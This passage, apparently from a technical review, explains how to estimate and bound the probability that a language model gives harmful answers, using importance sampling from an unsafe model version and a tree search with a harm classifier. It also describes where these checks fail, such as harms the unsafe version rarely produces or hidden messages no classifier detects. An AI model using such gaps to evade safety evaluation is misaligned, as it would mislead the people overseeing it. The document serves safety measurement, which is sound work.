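Suppose all harmful answers together have a probability of one in 10,000 under the original model and 0.2 under the unsafe version, and the ratio of the two probabilities is the same for each harmful answer. Of 500 draws from the unsafe version, about 100 are harmful, and each is weighted by that ratio, 0.0005. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct estimate of one in 10,000. With 500 draws from the original model, there is a 95 per cent chance of seeing no harmful answer.

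In their tests, the estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the estimates aren't guaranteed limits. If the original model can cause a kind of harm that the unsafe version almost never produces, the estimate will usually be too low. They also found that harmless-looking changes to a request's wording could change its risk by several orders of magnitude.

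The method also works for a combined sampler, which returns an answer y with probability at most R × g(y), where g(y) is the average of the s smallest probabilities the models assign to y. For a given prompt, the operator can draw answers from an unsafe version of one model and weight each harmful answer by R × g(y) divided by that version's probability for y. Harmless answers get a weight of zero. The average weight over all the draws estimates an upper bound on the probability that the sampler returns a harmful answer to that prompt.

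### Proven bounds on harmful output

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compute a guaranteed lower bound on the risk for one prompt. They treat all possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds a token.

1. Start with an empty answer.
2. Extend the most promising partial answer by its likeliest next tokens, for example the top 10. The search favors partial answers that are probable and whose internal activations resemble those of known harmful answers.
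3. If a classifier marks a partial answer as harmful, add its probability to the total and stop extending it.
4. Repeat until the computing budget runs out.

Every continuation of a harmful beginning counts as harmful, so the true risk is at least the total probability of the harmful beginnings the search finds. If the search misses some, the bound is lower but still valid.

In one test, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B how to make an explosive and counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms. Ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1 produced no harmful answers in about 1,000 tokens, which showed only that the risk was probably below about 5 per cent. Using the same number of tokens, a tree search proved that the risk was at least 4 in 10 million. The true risk could be anywhere between these two bounds.

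The search is less useful when harm is common. For a request about robbing a bank, ordinary sampling from Llama 3.1 8B produced harmful answers 8.6 per cent of the time. That was enough to show with high confidence that the risk was above 2.4 per cent, while the search proved only that it was at least about 4 in a billion.

A lower bound on risk can only prove that a model is not safe enough, though Nazeri and colleagues call their method a framework for safety certification. If an operator has assumed a risk of one in a billion, a proven lower bound of 4 in 10 million shows that the assumption is wrong for that prompt. The upper bounds still come from ordinary sampling. With the paper's two-sided 95 per cent intervals, showing that a risk is below one in a million takes about 3.7 million answers, none of them harmful. The method also needs a classifier that recognises the harm, so it can't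 find hidden messages or flaws that nobody knows how to detect.

An operator can use the same search to get a lower bound on a combined sampler's risk, but only from complete harmful answers. The sampler returns such an answer y on its first draw with probability g(y), so its risk is at least the sum of g(y) over the harmful answers found. Harmful beginnings are not enough, because the models may agree on a beginning and then continue so differently that the sampler accepts almost none of the complete answers.
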